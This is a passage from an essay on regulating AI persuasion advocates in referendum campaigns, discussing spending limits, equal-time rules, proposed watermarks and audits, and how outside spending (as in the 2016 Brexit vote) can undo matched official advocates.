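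The older rules would also work differently for AI advocates. A spending limit restricts how much talent a campaign can hire, but once good AI advocates are cheap, it mainly restricts how many people the campaign can reach. In written conversations, giving advocates equal time does little to keep them equal if one writes much faster than the other.

Recent proposals for AI in referendums concentrate on dangers other than unequal persuasion. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a campaign in which thousands of invented citizens drown out the opposition, and recommends watermarks on AI content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks would help people recognise the invented citizens, but they wouldn't make the real campaigns equally persuasive. A public platform could offer both sides the same advocate, and auditors could check whether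 it argued both cases equally well.

Even then, the official debate might be a small part of what people hear. Britain's two matched campaigns accounted for about 42% of campaigners' spending in 2016, and almost all of the spending gap between Remain and Leave came from other campaigners. A town could give both sides of the road-charge dispute the same advocate at its public meeting, and a delivery company could still pay for a better one to message residents at home.
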